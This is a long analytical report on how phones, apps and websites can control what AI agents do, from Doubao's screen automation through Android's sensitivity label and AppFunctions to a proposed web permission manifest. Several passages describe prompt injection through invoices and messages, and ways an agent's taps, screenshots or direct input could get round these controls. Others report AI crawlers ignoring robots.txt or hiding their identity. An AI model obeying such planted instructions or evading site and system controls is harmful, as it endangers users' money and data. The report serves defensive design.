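ByteDance argues that the phone belongs to its owner, who has asked for the help. *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* ("who decides on data authorization for AI agents"; 冀, 2026) develops the legal case. Suppose a person asks an agent to look up flights from Beijing to Hangzhou and book a window seat. If the agent needed the airline app's permission as well as the person's, the person could lawfully press the search button, but the agent would break the law by pressing it for them. Agents would need permission from thousands of apps, some run by competitors. Much of the burden would fall on people who most need the help, such as an elderly patient booking a hospital appointment or a disabled person faced with a complicated screen.

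An American case gives this view some support. Amazon had won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, whose browser contains an agent that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted the injunction, reasoning that the user was the one accessing Amazon and the agent was the user's tool. The court was interpreting an American computer-crime law, and the case continues, so the ruling is at most suggestive for China.

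The companies' first objection concerns fraud and liability. Banks answer to regulators for the payments they make, and a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. If banks must bear that risk, they can fairly ask for some say in how payments reach them.

They also object to where the screen images go. Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, told employees in January 2026 that sending recordings of people's screens to the cloud was "extremely unsafe and irresponsible", according to 世界新聞網's *騰訊、字節交火…馬化騰稱旗幟鮮明反對豆包手機操作模式*. ByteDance answered that it encrypts the images in transit, doesn't store them and doesn't train models on them. But Sacks describes a viral video, since removed, in which a user found their bank balance visible on other devices signed in to the same Doubao account. Images of a chat also include messages from other people, who haven't agreed to have them uploaded.

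In February 2026, videos circulated that appeared to show prompt injection attacks, in which malicious e-mails and text messages took control of the assistant. 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】網傳豆包手機助手涉安全漏洞，豆包* reports that ByteDance said the attack worked only if the user had asked the assistant to look at the malicious message. ByteDance added that nobody had sent it a detailed report of the flaw, that it had strengthened the protections anyway, and that the videos were part of an organised smear campaign. Even if they were, its main defence is weak, because people will ask an assistant to read their messages in normal use. Anyone who says "pay this invoice" has asked it to read whatever the supplier wrote.

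Critics of the app companies think the dispute is mostly over traffic. Shopping apps make money by charging merchants to show their products first. If an agent does the searching, merchants may prefer to pay the company behind the agent, and ByteDance has advertising and shopping businesses of its own. *你的AI助手要被App挡在门外？* (宁, 2026) reports on a Fudan University seminar where two lawyers said that commercial interest was the real reason platforms shut out other companies' agents, and that security was often just the reason they gave publicly.

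The rewards that ByteDance gave up in December suggest that the critics are only partly right. Apps pay small sums to people who watch advertisements or visit every day. An owner may be happy to have an agent collect these sums overnight, but the app is then paying for attention that nobody gave, and the owner can't consent to that on the app's behalf.

The owner's consent is also often less specific than it sounds. The pseudonymous security expert pointed out that people who choose the assistant cannot choose which apps it may operate. 冀, who wants the user's authorization to be the basic rule, concedes that one general authorization may not match a particular task, and that platforms have legitimate reason to worry about large-scale automation beyond what the user authorized.

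Speakers at the Fudan seminar broadly agreed that requiring the app's permission as well as the owner's is unnecessary for everyday errands but reasonable for payments. That seems right, though one speaker warned that people will disagree about where to draw the line between errands and serious financial interests. Booking a train ticket, for example, is both an errand and a payment. A sensible rule would let the owner's consent cover the search and give the bank a say in how the payment is made.

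### Silence as consent

ByteDance introduced its own response when it released the consumer version of the assistant on 14 September 2026, with screen operation as a beta feature. The company published a protocol, SAEP, that lets an app's developer declare whether the assistant may operate the app. The developer can also refuse in part, by barring the assistant from sensitive pages, simulated typing, changes to settings or particular actions such as deleting a post.

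萬 writes in *字節豆包手機推AI自動操作App 微信、淘寶等155款應用拒接入* that if an app's developer says nothing, the assistant would in principle not operate the app for the first 30 days. ByteDance would then gradually open the app to the assistant, depending on the level of risk.

When the 30 days ended on 14 October, 155 apps had refused. Tencent and its affiliates accounted for 66 of them and Alibaba and its affiliates for 23, together 57% of the list. Both companies are promoting their own agents, which fits the theory that the refusals are part of a fight over traffic. But they also run a large share of China's popular apps and games, so they would make up much of any such list. Several banks and the three big telecoms operators also refused, and they have less to fear from lost advertising.

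Whether developers must opt in or opt out matters more than how many do. 杨 (2026), in *授权分野、制度围栏，AI手机走到十字路口*, notes that if developers must opt in, small ones may never do so, and agents will work only with the biggest apps. If they must opt out, thousands of developers have to keep track of a protocol they didn't create. A small credit union that has never heard of SAEP would then be included without having consented.

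On 21 October, ByteDance restricted the assistant's operation of all financial apps, including those for banking, payments, trusts and credit, whether or not their developers had refused it. The refusal list had by then grown to 166, according to *豆包手机助手主动限制AI对金融类应用的操作能力*, a report in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. The restriction is prudent, but it depends on ByteDance because INJECT_EVENTS has no setting that excludes banks. Developers who have refused must therefore trust ByteDance to respect their refusal.

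### Chinese rules and court decisions

On the day the first phone went on sale, a Chinese industry committee on cloud computing standards issued a guideline on *dual authorization*, which requires an agent to have permission from both the user and the app. The agent must not imitate a user to get past an app's verification. It should also work through standard interfaces and identify itself in a way the app can recognise, so that a bank doesn't have to guess whether it is dealing with the agent or the user. The committee acknowledged in the guideline that a robust system will take time to build.

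On 30 April 2026 the Guangzhou Internet Court heard what 杨 calls the first unfair-competition case involving an AI agent and issued an interim order the same day. 杨 reads the order as judicial recognition of dual authorization, but an interim order only stops conduct while a case goes on and doesn't settle the law. 冀 argues that dual authorization grew out of individual cases decided under a general clause and shouldn't become a universal rule. In his reading, the test under the competition law as revised in 2025 is how a company obtained another company's data, and the law forbids fraud, coercion and getting around technical protections. Even under that test, a court might well decide that an agent gets around a technical protection if it disguises its taps to get past an app's block on automated ones.

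A user's consent also does not always protect a tool's supplier from liability. In September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court published a model case about a device that refreshed a delivery app and grabbed orders for couriers without their touching the screen. Although the couriers had bought it willingly, a Guangzhou court ordered the seller to pay the platform's operators three million yuan because the device harmed the operators and the couriers who competed fairly, according to 第一财经's *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例* (2026). The device was not an AI agent, and it gave its users an edge over rivals, whereas having an agent pay an invoice does not.

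The national government has moved more cautiously. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other departments issued opinions on agents that set out principles and a scheme for grading risks. *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, describes the opinions as a policy document. In August China's payment industry association launched a voluntary pact on agents, and work began on a mandatory national standard.

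Seven national guidance standards, published in June, include an identity code for agents. By late July more than 2,000 agents had one, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準應用推進，首批智能體身份碼完成發放*, and the market regulator plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory eventually. A bank can use the code to identify an agent, but only if the agent presents it, and a tap sent through INJECT_EVENTS carries no code.

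### WeChat's interface and the invoice

Tencent has meanwhile begun to offer agents another way to use WeChat. In June 2026 WeChat made an AI connection available to developers of *mini-programs*, the small apps that run inside it. Tencent is also working with phone makers, including Honor, to let a phone's assistant use some WeChat functions with authorization, according to 聯合新聞網's *不願讓AI操作 豆包手機遭逾百款App拒絕*. The assistant sends a request to Tencent's software instead of tapping on the screen.

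Such a channel solves much of the attribution problem, because only agents use it. It can also limit what agents do. For example, WeChat can let them order a taxi but not read old messages. The drawback is that Tencent, a competitor of ByteDance, decides which functions exist and which assistants may use them.

If the owner of a NaviX Ultra now asks the assistant to pay the 240-euro invoice, it can read the invoice and find the supplier's account number. Under ByteDance's restriction of 21 October, it should not operate the bank's app, so the owner has to enter the payment. Instructions planted in the invoice can then no longer make the assistant tap "Pay". They might still lead it to open a tax return and send the contents through an app that hasn't refused it, since the restriction covers financial apps and not the owner's documents. The owner may also still copy a fraudster's account number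 from the invoice by hand.

The owner also loses most of the help they asked for. To get that help safely, they would need a bank that accepted a request to prepare only this payment and left the final approval to the owner. The companies named in WeChat's first test sell goods, meals, taxi rides and travel, and none of them is a bank.

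## Android's label for sensitive screen elements

Android's accessibilityDataSensitive label lets developers restrict access to a single element on the screen. It is an *annotation*, a machine-readable label that governs who may read or operate something. A bank can put it on one button or line of text, and Android enforces it. This is much finer control than Taobao used when it kept the Doubao assistant out of its app by refusing logins on the whole phone.

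Google presents the label as a defence against malware. *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025) describes malicious apps that use Android's accessibility interface to read passwords and financial details off the screen and to inject touches. Agents can use the same interface, so the label affects them too.

### How Android enforces the label

Software that reads and operates other apps through the accessibility interface runs as an *accessibility service*, which the owner has to switch on. Android then handles a labelled element like this:

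1. The bank's developer adds the label to a *view*, Android's term for a screen element such as a text field or button. This takes one line of code.
2. The developer of the accessibility service states in a metadata file whether it is an accessibility tool, meaning software for people with disabilities. The attribute is called isAccessibilityTool.
3. When the service tries to read or operate something on the bank's screen, Android looks up that attribute. A declared tool gets access.
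4. If the service isn't a declared tool, Android checks whether the view has the label. If it does, the service can neither read the view nor interact with it.

Android checks the service before the label where it can, because checking the label every time was slow. Norman measured the cost in a scrolling test for *Tweak behavior of isAccessibilityDataPrivate() to reduce CPU usage*, a change to Android's source code that uses an earlier name for the label. Looking up the label took 71.6% of the processor time used by Android's framework code before the change and 0.25% after it. Part of the saving came from storing the label's value instead of working it out each time. Saltzer and Schroeder were suspicious of stored results, and this one is safe only if Android updates it whenever the app changes the label.

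Apps also send notifications when their screens change, and these could reveal an account balance. Norman explains in *Dispatch A11yEvents regardless of the AccessibilityDataPrivate property* that apps send these notifications whether or not a view has the label, and that Android filters them later, when passing them to accessibility services. Android's screen reader, TalkBack, can therefore receive a notification that Android withholds from an undeclared service.

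The label has three settings: yes, no and automatic. On automatic, Android treats a view as sensitive if its developer has already protected it against *tapjacking*, in which a malicious app covers a button so that the user taps it without knowing. A bank that has already added the older protection to its app therefore gets the new one without changing anything.

### The flags on a touch

An accessibility service can invoke a button's "press" action or send a tap to a position on the screen. If a label blocked only the "press" action, an agent that couldn't find the "Confirm" button through the interface could easily get around the label by tapping where the button usually is.

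*Stop non-tool A11yServices from injecting gestures onto sensitive views* (Norman) addresses taps that accessibility services make on sensitive views. Android attaches a set of flags to each touch. One flag (0x800 in the code) means that the touch came from an accessibility service of any kind. Another (0x1000) means that the service has declared itself an accessibility tool. Android drops a touch on a view labelled as sensitive if the touch has the first flag but not the second.

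| Source of the touch | Accessibility service flag | Accessibility tool flag | Effect on a labelled view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's finger | No | No | Works |
| A declared accessibility tool | Yes | Yes | Works |
| Any other accessibility service | Yes | No | Android drops the touch |

Norman tested this by hand with a service that swiped across the phone's security and privacy settings. The phone ignored the swipe unless the service declared itself a tool.

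These flags distinguish between kinds of assistive software, unlike the injected flag on Windows. But Android leaves both out of its public programming interface, so the bank's developers aren't supposed to use them in their own rules. The developers might want to let an undeclared service tap the search box but require a fingerprint when the same service taps "Confirm", but the label only lets them allow or block a tap.

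### Android 14 or Android 16?

Google's documentation gives two different Android versions for the label's introduction. Google's *Class android.view.View* (2023), a list of changes to the programming interface, includes the label and its three settings among the additions in API level 34, which is Android 14. Microsoft's *View.IsAccessibilityDataSensitive Property*, a reference for people who write Android apps with Microsoft's tools, gives the same level. Yet Google's security guide on tapjacking dates the label to "Android 16 (API level 16)", a pairing that must be a slip, since Android 16 is API level 36. Manuel and Clifford also present the label as a new defence in Android 16.

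The label dates from Android 14. Norman's rule for dropping taps relies on the label and came later, which may be why Google now associates the whole defence with Android 16, though Google hasn't given that explanation. A bank whose customers have older phones can set the label, but some phones that recognise it may not drop the taps.

### Who may declare an accessibility tool

Everything depends on the isAccessibilityTool attribute, and the service's own developer sets it. Malware could simply claim to be a screen reader.

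Google therefore backs the attribute with rules for its app store. According to Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API*, an app may declare itself an accessibility tool only if its primary purpose is to support people with disabilities. Screen readers, braille systems, and switch or voice input for people with motor impairments qualify, but password managers, automation tools and assistants do not. Developers must describe the disabilities their app is meant to help with and send a video of the app in use. Manuel and Clifford write that Google Play will reject an app that falsely declares itself an accessibility tool, and that Google Play Protect, the malware scanner on Android phones, will block it.

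These checks help, but the label is only as reliable as they are. A false declaration could still get through on a phone that runs Android without Google's services, or before Play Protect recognises the app.

Google Play also restricts agents. According to Google's *Preview* of its policy changes, apps that autonomously initiate, plan and execute actions or decisions may not use the accessibility interface from 28 January 2026. Google describes this as a clarification of existing rules. Fixed scripts, such as "if this happens, do that", are still allowed. Verified accessibility tools are exempt if their autonomous features serve their core purpose of helping people with disabilities.

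An ordinary AI agent from Google Play therefore shouldn't use the accessibility interface, whether or not the bank has labelled anything. The label matters mainly for agents that people install from elsewhere and for Google Play agents that break the rule.

### The invoice on the bank's transfer screen

Suppose the bank labels the balance, the recipient field and the "Confirm" button on its transfer screen as sensitive. The phone's owner has installed an agent from outside Google Play that works as an undeclared accessibility service, and asks it to pay the 240-euro invoice.

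| | Balance | Recipient field | "Confirm" button |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Screen reader (declared tool)** | Reads it aloud | Reads it and lets the owner fill it in | Presses it when the owner chooses |
| **Agent (undeclared service)** | Cannot read it | Cannot read it or fill it in | Cannot press it |
| **Owner, by hand** | Sees it | Sees it and types in it | Taps it |

The agent can read the invoice and tell the owner the supplier's account number, but the owner has to enter it, which is safe but not very helpful.

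The bank could instead label only the balance and the "Confirm" button. The agent could then fill in the recipient and the amount, and the owner could check them and tap "Confirm". This comes much closer to least privilege, since the agent can prepare the payment but cannot see the balance or send money. If an instruction hidden in the invoice made the agent enter a different recipient, the owner would still have to confirm the payment.

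The label offers little control beyond this. It blocks reading and operating together, so the bank can't let the agent check the recipient's name without also letting it change the name. It treats all undeclared services alike, so the owner can't exempt an agent they trust. It also can't include a condition such as "up to 240 euros, to this supplier".

### Screenshots and other ways around the label

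The label controls access through the accessibility interface. An agent that takes screenshots can still read an account balance labelled sensitive, because Android draws the balance on the screen for the owner to see.

To prevent that, the bank needs FLAG_SECURE, the separate setting that blacks out secure windows in screenshots. It covers the whole window instead of a single element, so the owner can't screenshot a payment as a record either. FLAG_SECURE blocks only images, so an agent that knows where the buttons are can still tap them. A bank that wants to keep an agent from seeing or operating its transfer screen needs both the label and FLAG_SECURE.

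In 2025 Google demonstrated a version of Project Astra, its experimental assistant, that could operate an Android phone. According to Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025), the prototype used screen recording to see the screen and the accessibility interface to tap. An undeclared agent of this kind would be able to see everything on a transfer screen that had the label but not FLAG_SECURE, but couldn't press "Confirm".

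Input from other parts of the system is a bigger gap. Norman's code drops only touches that have the accessibility service flag. The Doubao assistant tapped using the INJECT_EVENTS permission instead, and the code would not stop those taps. So the label would probably not have helped the Chinese banks.

The label also doesn't stop an AI agent that runs inside a declared accessibility tool. Android would let the agent read the balance and press "Confirm", just as TalkBack can. The label separates software by its declared purpose, so a person or an AI model may be choosing the actions in either group.

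### The cost to people with disabilities

Manuel and Clifford write that the label protects people without affecting their experience of legitimate accessibility tools. That is true only if every legitimate tool is declared as an accessibility tool. A screen reader that a volunteer wrote years ago may lack that declaration, and its user would then find no balance and no "Confirm" button on the transfer screen, perhaps with no explanation.

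Google's definition also excludes software that some disabled people depend on. Google gives the example of a general voice assistant, which would help people with motor impairments in some situations but doesn't qualify because it serves a much wider public. Someone who can't use their hands reliably and pays bills through such an assistant could keep access to their account by switching to a voice-control tool and dictating each step, but would lose the help of having something else carry out the steps. That help may matter even more to someone who has trouble with memory or concentration.

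If the definition were widened so that any app that helps some disabled people could declare itself an accessibility tool, malware could easily make the same claim. Google tried to restrict the accessibility interface in 2017 but retreated after a backlash from developers who had legitimate uses for it, according to XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*.

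The exemption for verified tools seems a better answer. An agent built for people with motor impairments could then work on the transfer screen despite the label. But if a planted instruction in an invoice misled that agent, the label wouldn't stop it from pressing "Confirm". The people who most need an agent would therefore be less protected from its mistakes than other users, and they would need another safeguard, such as a confirmation step that they can complete and the agent can't.

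On the automatic setting, a developer who once protected a screen against tapjacking now also unintentionally shuts out every undeclared service, possibly without having thought about assistive software. Developers can prevent this by setting the label to "no" on those views, but only if they know to do so. They could also shut services out deliberately. For example, the developer of a shopping app could label every button to keep agents away for commercial reasons, even buttons that show nothing sensitive.

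### Advanced Protection in Android 17

Advanced Protection is an optional mode that switches on Android's strongest defences together, mainly for people at high risk of attack. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) announces that in Android 17 the mode removes access to the accessibility interface from all apps that aren't labelled as accessibility tools, so it no longer leaves the decision about accessibility services to each app's developer.

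Android Authority's *Android's Advanced Protection Mode now targets your favorite customization, automation apps* (2026) reported the change in February, based on an early test version. Android revoked the permission from apps that already had it and stopped the owner from granting it again. For example, dynamicSpot, an app that shows notifications in a floating bubble, appeared greyed out with a message that Advanced Protection had restricted it. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* repeated the test on a later version and found that the owner could use dynamicSpot only by turning the whole mode off.

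In the invoice example, this means the undeclared agent can't read or tap anything through the accessibility interface, even if the bank has labelled nothing. This rule is much stronger than the label, and it doesn't depend on thousands of developers marking the right buttons.

The mode is also much blunter. A journalist who is a likely target for spyware and relies on an undeclared tool has to choose between the tool and the protection. Turning the mode off also disables its other defences, such as USB protection and a log for investigating suspected break-ins. Google plans to let organisations switch the mode on for phones they manage, so an employer may make that choice for the employee.

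### Android's permission for screen automation

*Android Computer Control* describes another way for agents to use the screen, a framework Google has built for assistants that the phone's manufacturer preinstalls. The assistant needs a privileged permission, ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, and Android asks the owner before letting it operate the apps it has requested. Android then runs those apps on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant takes screenshots and sends taps, swipes and text.

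This has advantages over an accessibility service. The assistant must name the apps it wants to use, up to six in a session. utzcoz (2026), who analysed Android's source code, found a strict mode that keeps the assistant from opening other apps. Android also always blocks the assistant from the part of the system that handles permissions, so it can't approve new ones during a session. The session can't start while the phone is locked, and the owner can watch it live, stop it or take over.

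Google's assistant, Gemini, uses this kind of automation for errands such as ordering food or booking a ride. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists three permission settings: always allow, ask every time and do not allow. Gemini may pause and ask the owner to take control to sign in, enter payment details or complete a transaction. But Google warns that hidden instructions in an app or e-mail might lead Gemini to place an order without confirmation. Google also tells owners they are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases.

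The label on the bank's "Confirm" button probably doesn't block taps from an assistant that uses Computer Control. Those taps come from a virtual touchscreen, according to utzcoz, and Norman's rule drops only touches from accessibility services. Whether Gemini stops before "Confirm" therefore seems to depend on Gemini, much as keeping Doubao out of financial apps depended on ByteDance. Google tells developers that an assistant can operate their apps without any changes to the apps. It adds that an assistant may choose to limit which apps it automates, but its guide describes no way for a bank to refuse.

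Android can identify which touches came from the virtual touchscreen, but that isn't enough to identify who chose them. When the owner takes over through the live view, Android sends the owner's touches through a second virtual touchscreen, utzcoz found. A bank that rejected touches from all virtual touchscreens would then reject the owner's tap on "Confirm". The assistant can avoid this by handing the app back to the phone's main display, where the owner can tap the button directly.

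Android may soon make it easier for owners to see which agents on their phones can access information or take actions within apps. Android Authority's *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (2026) describes a new "Agents" page in the privacy settings that is meant to list them, but the page was still empty when the outlet tried it.

### AppFunctions

An agent doesn't have to use the bank's screen if the bank offers it a function to call. Google's *Overview of AppFunctions* compares these functions to MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, except that they run on the phone. The app's developer declares each function and the information it needs. Android keeps an index of the functions, and software with the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission can find and call them.

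For the invoice, the bank could declare a "prepare payment" function, and its app would show the owner the finished payment to approve. The agent would never see the balance, because the bank hasn't declared a function that returns it. With AppFunctions, the bank lists what an agent may do instead of having to find and label everything an agent shouldn't touch. If the bank forgets to list something, the agent can't reach it through AppFunctions.

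utzcoz traced what happens when an agent calls a function:

1. Android checks that the caller is the app it claims to be.
2. If the phone belongs to an employer, Android checks whether the employer's policy allows the call.
3. It checks that the agent has the permission and a grant for this particular app. Android keeps a list of approved agents, identified by their digital signatures, and the owner can allow or deny each combination of agent and app.
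4. It checks that the function is switched on.
5. It starts the bank's service and passes on the request, together with the agent's name and signature.

The last step gives the bank a reliable record that an agent made the request and which agent it was. The bank lacked this record on the Doubao phone. With it, the bank could accept requests from one agent and refuse another's, but it would still need its own rule about amounts and suppliers.

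AppFunctions work on Android 16 and later, but Google still calls them experimental. As of May 2026, only selected testers could use them with Gemini. Offering a safe function does little to protect a bank if an assistant can still open the same app through Computer Control and tap through the transfer screen.

Android keeps a history of the calls, recording the agent, the app, the time and whether the call came from a user's request or a schedule. The agent supplies that last detail, so a misled agent could record a payment as one the owner had requested. Android deletes the entries after seven days, so the record may be gone by the time an owner notices a wrong payment on a monthly bank statement.

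## A permission file for web agents

Android can enforce a bank's label because it controls the phone, but a website doesn't control a customer's browser, so it can only publish rules and rely on agents to follow them. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard file for these rules, agent-permissions.json. This is perhaps the most explicit proposal so far for annotations written specifically for AI agents.

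The permission file is modelled on robots.txt, a text file that dates from 1994. Sites use robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for search engines and AI companies, which pages they may read. But agents also fill in forms, press buttons and send messages, and a site can't use robots.txt to set a rule such as "check the available seats, but don't pay without a person's approval".

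Marro and colleagues say that many sites therefore block everything that looks automated. De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues report some evidence for this in *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). They sent two automated visitors that openly identified themselves to 555 merchants' sites. At 105 of the sites (18.9%), neither visitor could read even the home page. The share was 43% among the 35 travel sites. The researchers work for a company with a commercial interest in assessing merchants, and each result comes from a single observation.

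### Rules for elements and rules for actions

A site puts the file at a fixed location, /.well-known/agent-permissions.json. A page can also link to a file of its own, which then replaces the general one for that page. The file uses JSON, a common text format for structured data, and has up to four parts:

- *Metadata* gives the version of the format, the date of the last update and the author.
- *Resource rules* control what agents may do with particular elements of a page.
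- *Action guidelines* describe permitted and forbidden behaviour in ordinary sentences.
- *API references* point to interfaces that agents can use instead of the page, such as an MCP connection.

Only the metadata and the resource rules are mandatory.

A resource rule combines a verb, such as "click_element" or "read_content", a selector, and a yes or no. Selectors come from CSS, the language web designers use to set fonts and colours. "#post" picks out the element with the identifier "post", ".no-agent" picks out every element in the class "no-agent", and "*" matches everything. A rule can also have conditions. In one of the paper's examples, agents may click "Post" at most ten times an hour. In another, they may follow any link, but only after a person confirms.

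Action guidelines begin with MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD or SHOULD NOT. One example requires agents to add "_bot" to the username when they create an account. Another forbids direct messages, except to the site's administrators.

A site needs both kinds of rule because an action rarely corresponds to a single button. Booking a flight may take a dozen clicks, most of them harmless on their own. The site could forbid the last click, but it might have three pages that lead to a booking and leave the button on one of them unlabelled. A guideline against booking flights covers all three pages, but somebody or something has to interpret it, because a program that looks at one click at a time can't recognise a booking.

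### A manifest for the invoice

Suppose the agent is paying the 240-euro invoice on the bank's website instead of in its app. The bank could publish a manifest like this one, which follows the format of the paper's examples, although the identifiers and the names inside the metadata are illustrative:

```json
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-11-02",
    "author": "Example Bank"
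  },
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "#balance", "allowed": false },
    { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "#payee-name", "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#payment-draft", "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 5, "window_seconds": 3600 } } },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#add-payee", "allowed": true,
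      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#confirm", "allowed": false }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST NOT", "description": "Set up recurring payments." },
    { "directive": "SHOULD", "description": "Warn the customer if the payee's name does not match the invoice." }
  ]
}
```

The agent may draft up to five payments an hour and read the payee's name. It needs the person's approval to add a payee, and it may not read the balance or press "Confirm". These rules are more precise than Android's label, which can't block reading and operating separately.

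If the agent tries to press "Confirm" anyway, the check works like this:

1. When the agent opens the payment page, its software looks for a link to a special file for that page. If there is none, it fetches the site's general file.
2. A library checks that the file is in the right format and stores a copy.
3. The model decides to click "Confirm" and passes the command to the driver, the program that operates the browser for it.
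4. Before carrying out the command, the driver looks for a rule with the verb "click_element" and a selector that matches the button.
5. It finds the last resource rule, which forbids the click, and blocks the command. The click never reaches the page.

For "Add payee", the driver would find a rule that allows the click with a condition attached, so it would prompt the person before continuing.

The model has no part in the last two steps, so even if a line hidden in the invoice makes it try to send the money at once, the driver blocks the click. David C recommends this kind of fixed limit outside the model as a defense against prompt injection. The limit works only while the agent has no way to act except through the driver. A script that controlled the browser directly could avoid the driver's check, and so could an agent that used SendInput to click in an ordinary browser window.

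### What software can check exactly

| Rule in the bank's manifest | What applies it | How exact the check is |
|---|---|---|
| Don't click "Confirm" | The driver | Exact, as long as the selector matches the right button |
| Draft at most five payments an hour | The driver | Exact for one agent, but two agents working for the same customer would each keep their own count |
| Don't read the balance | The driver | Exact for the page's text, but harder for screenshots |
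| Ask a person before adding a payee | The driver | It can check that it asked, but may not know whether a person answered |
| Don't set up recurring payments | The model | Depends on what the model counts as recurring |
| Warn about a name that doesn't match | The model | Depends on the model's judgement |

The ban on reading the balance is less secure than it looks, because the bank's server has already sent the balance to the browser by the time the driver applies the ban. To enforce it, the driver would have to remove the number from the text it gives the model and black it out in every screenshot.

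The guidelines leave more room for error. A single payment scheduled for next month probably isn't a recurring payment, but an agent that schedules one every month has set up something very similar. Marro and colleagues admit that including guidelines in the model's instructions can't guarantee that the model will follow them.

The guidelines also give attackers another place to hide instructions. A malicious site could write that agents MUST send it the customer's last three bank statements. Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted text and to compare it with the user's intent. That is sound, but it's awkward to ask a model to both obey and distrust the same text. A simpler policy would be to accept only guidelines that forbid something. This would block the request for bank statements, but it would also block useful requests, such as the one to include "_bot"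 in usernames.

Neither kind of rule can limit the payment to 240 euros for this supplier. The bank writes one manifest for all its customers and doesn't know what any of them has asked an agent to do, so that limit has to come from the task the person gave the agent.

Marro and colleagues built a Python library for agents and a tool that generates manifests. A site owner can give the tool an instruction such as "don't let agents register an account", and it searches the site for the relevant elements and writes the rules. The two programs show that the format is workable, but the paper doesn't report any experiments with agents, how often models follow the guidelines, or how many websites have adopted the format.

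The format also has competitors. The *Agent-to-Web Framework (A2WF) Community Group* at W3C, a web standards body, aims to develop machine-readable policies for the same purpose. Wolfgang Wimmer proposed the group in March 2026. W3C hosts such groups without endorsing their work.

### Can a site make agents obey?

A site can't force an agent to read the manifest, follow it or even admit to being an agent. Marro and colleagues deliberately leave out enforcement because many small sites couldn't afford it. They suspect that many agents would comply if they knew the rules. Compliant agents would be less likely to run into blocks and CAPTCHAs, which gives their developers a reason to support the manifest. If popular libraries checked it by default, a company would have to choose to ignore it, risking its reputation and perhaps legal trouble. Sites could then concentrate on blocking the agents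 that break the rules.

Marro and colleagues point to robots.txt as a precedent. The large search engines have consistently followed it, even though nothing forces them to. But search engines and websites both gain from the arrangement, and the researchers concede that scrapers, which aim to collect as much data as possible, often ignore the file.

AI companies have a mixed record of obeying robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) describes an earlier small test in which seven AI bots visited a site. Six had promised to respect robots.txt and did. The seventh, ByteDance's Bytespider, had made no promise and ignored the file. The paper's own, much larger study found that bots obey stricter instructions less often, according to de Valois-Franklin and colleagues. If agents behave the same way, they would be most likely to break the strict rules that matter most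 to a bank, such as the ban on "Confirm". *terms.txt* (2026) recounts a case from August 2025, in which the internet company Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had banned its crawler.

Companies also disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a person has asked for the page. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) reports that OpenAI says robots.txt "rules may not apply" to such visits, while Anthropic says its bots respect the file, with no exception for these visits. xAI's documentation doesn't address the question. An agent paying an invoice is always acting on a person's request, so a company that took OpenAI's view could argue that a permission manifest may not apply to the agent either.

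A deeper problem with the plan to block only the agents that break the rules is that a site sometimes can't tell whether a rule was broken without knowing who acted. The bank's manifest forbids agents to press "Confirm", but the customer is free to press it, so the bank has to know who clicked. Marro and colleagues write that the relevant question is whether a visitor follows the site's rules, not whether the visitor is automated, but the bank has to answer both questions when a rule applies only to agents.

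Websites often have trouble identifying agents. *FP-Agent* (2026) notes that many agents run in browsers based on Chromium, the software behind Google Chrome, and send the same generic browser name as a person's browser. Web Bot Auth, an emerging scheme in which agents sign their requests cryptographically, can prove who sent a request, but only for agents that take part. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) found that some AI chatbots also fetch pages under generic names, so a site that blocks the known names may still miss them.

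Agents now have a reason to stay anonymous. Three of the four large merchants that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues studied in detail refused to show their offer pages to visitors that identified themselves. The researchers then used an AI assistant in a person's ordinary browser, which didn't announce the assistant, to open public pages on three sites that had refused those visitors. A manifest could reverse this incentive, but only if sites stop blocking agents that identify themselves. Sites have little reason to stop until they have seen those agents follow the rules.

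A rival proposal, agents.txt, would have the site's server enforce the rules. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) suggests that agents declare their identity and purpose with each request, so that the server can apply different rules to personal agents and to crawlers that collect training data. The server would also require some agents to present a token that it can verify. For the rest, the scheme still depends on honest declarations. The example file bans the category "malicious-bot", but a malicious bot is unlikely to declare itself as one, and a crawler could claim to be a personal agent.

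The voluntary approach is more convincing as a safeguard against careless or deceived agents than against dishonest developers. A developer who wants to avoid accidents can switch on the driver's check, knowing it will stop the agent from pressing "Confirm" by mistake. The bank can't rely on the check, because a dishonest developer can leave it off.

### What a desktop system would need

An operating system could improve on this by enforcing similar rules for the programs it runs. It would first need stable names for their buttons and fields. If the bank's developers rename "confirm" to "pay-now" in a redesign, the rule matches nothing and the ban stops working without anyone noticing. Stable names are harder to get in desktop programs, because a button may have no identifier except its visible text, which changes with the language.

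*CI4A* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to provide such names. The researchers modified 23 kinds of component in Ant Design, a popular library of ready-made menus, forms and tables for websites. Each component on a page has a unique identifier and a list of actions, such as "setValue" or "submit", with the kind of data each action accepts. The software rejects invalid data before carrying out an action. On sites rebuilt with these components, their agent completed 86.3% of 182 tasks. The best existing agent they tested completed 70.3% and took more than twice as many steps. They designed the system to make agents more reliable, not to restrict them, but it gives developers a practical reason to name their buttons. Permission rules could use the same identifiers if they stayed the same between versions of a program.

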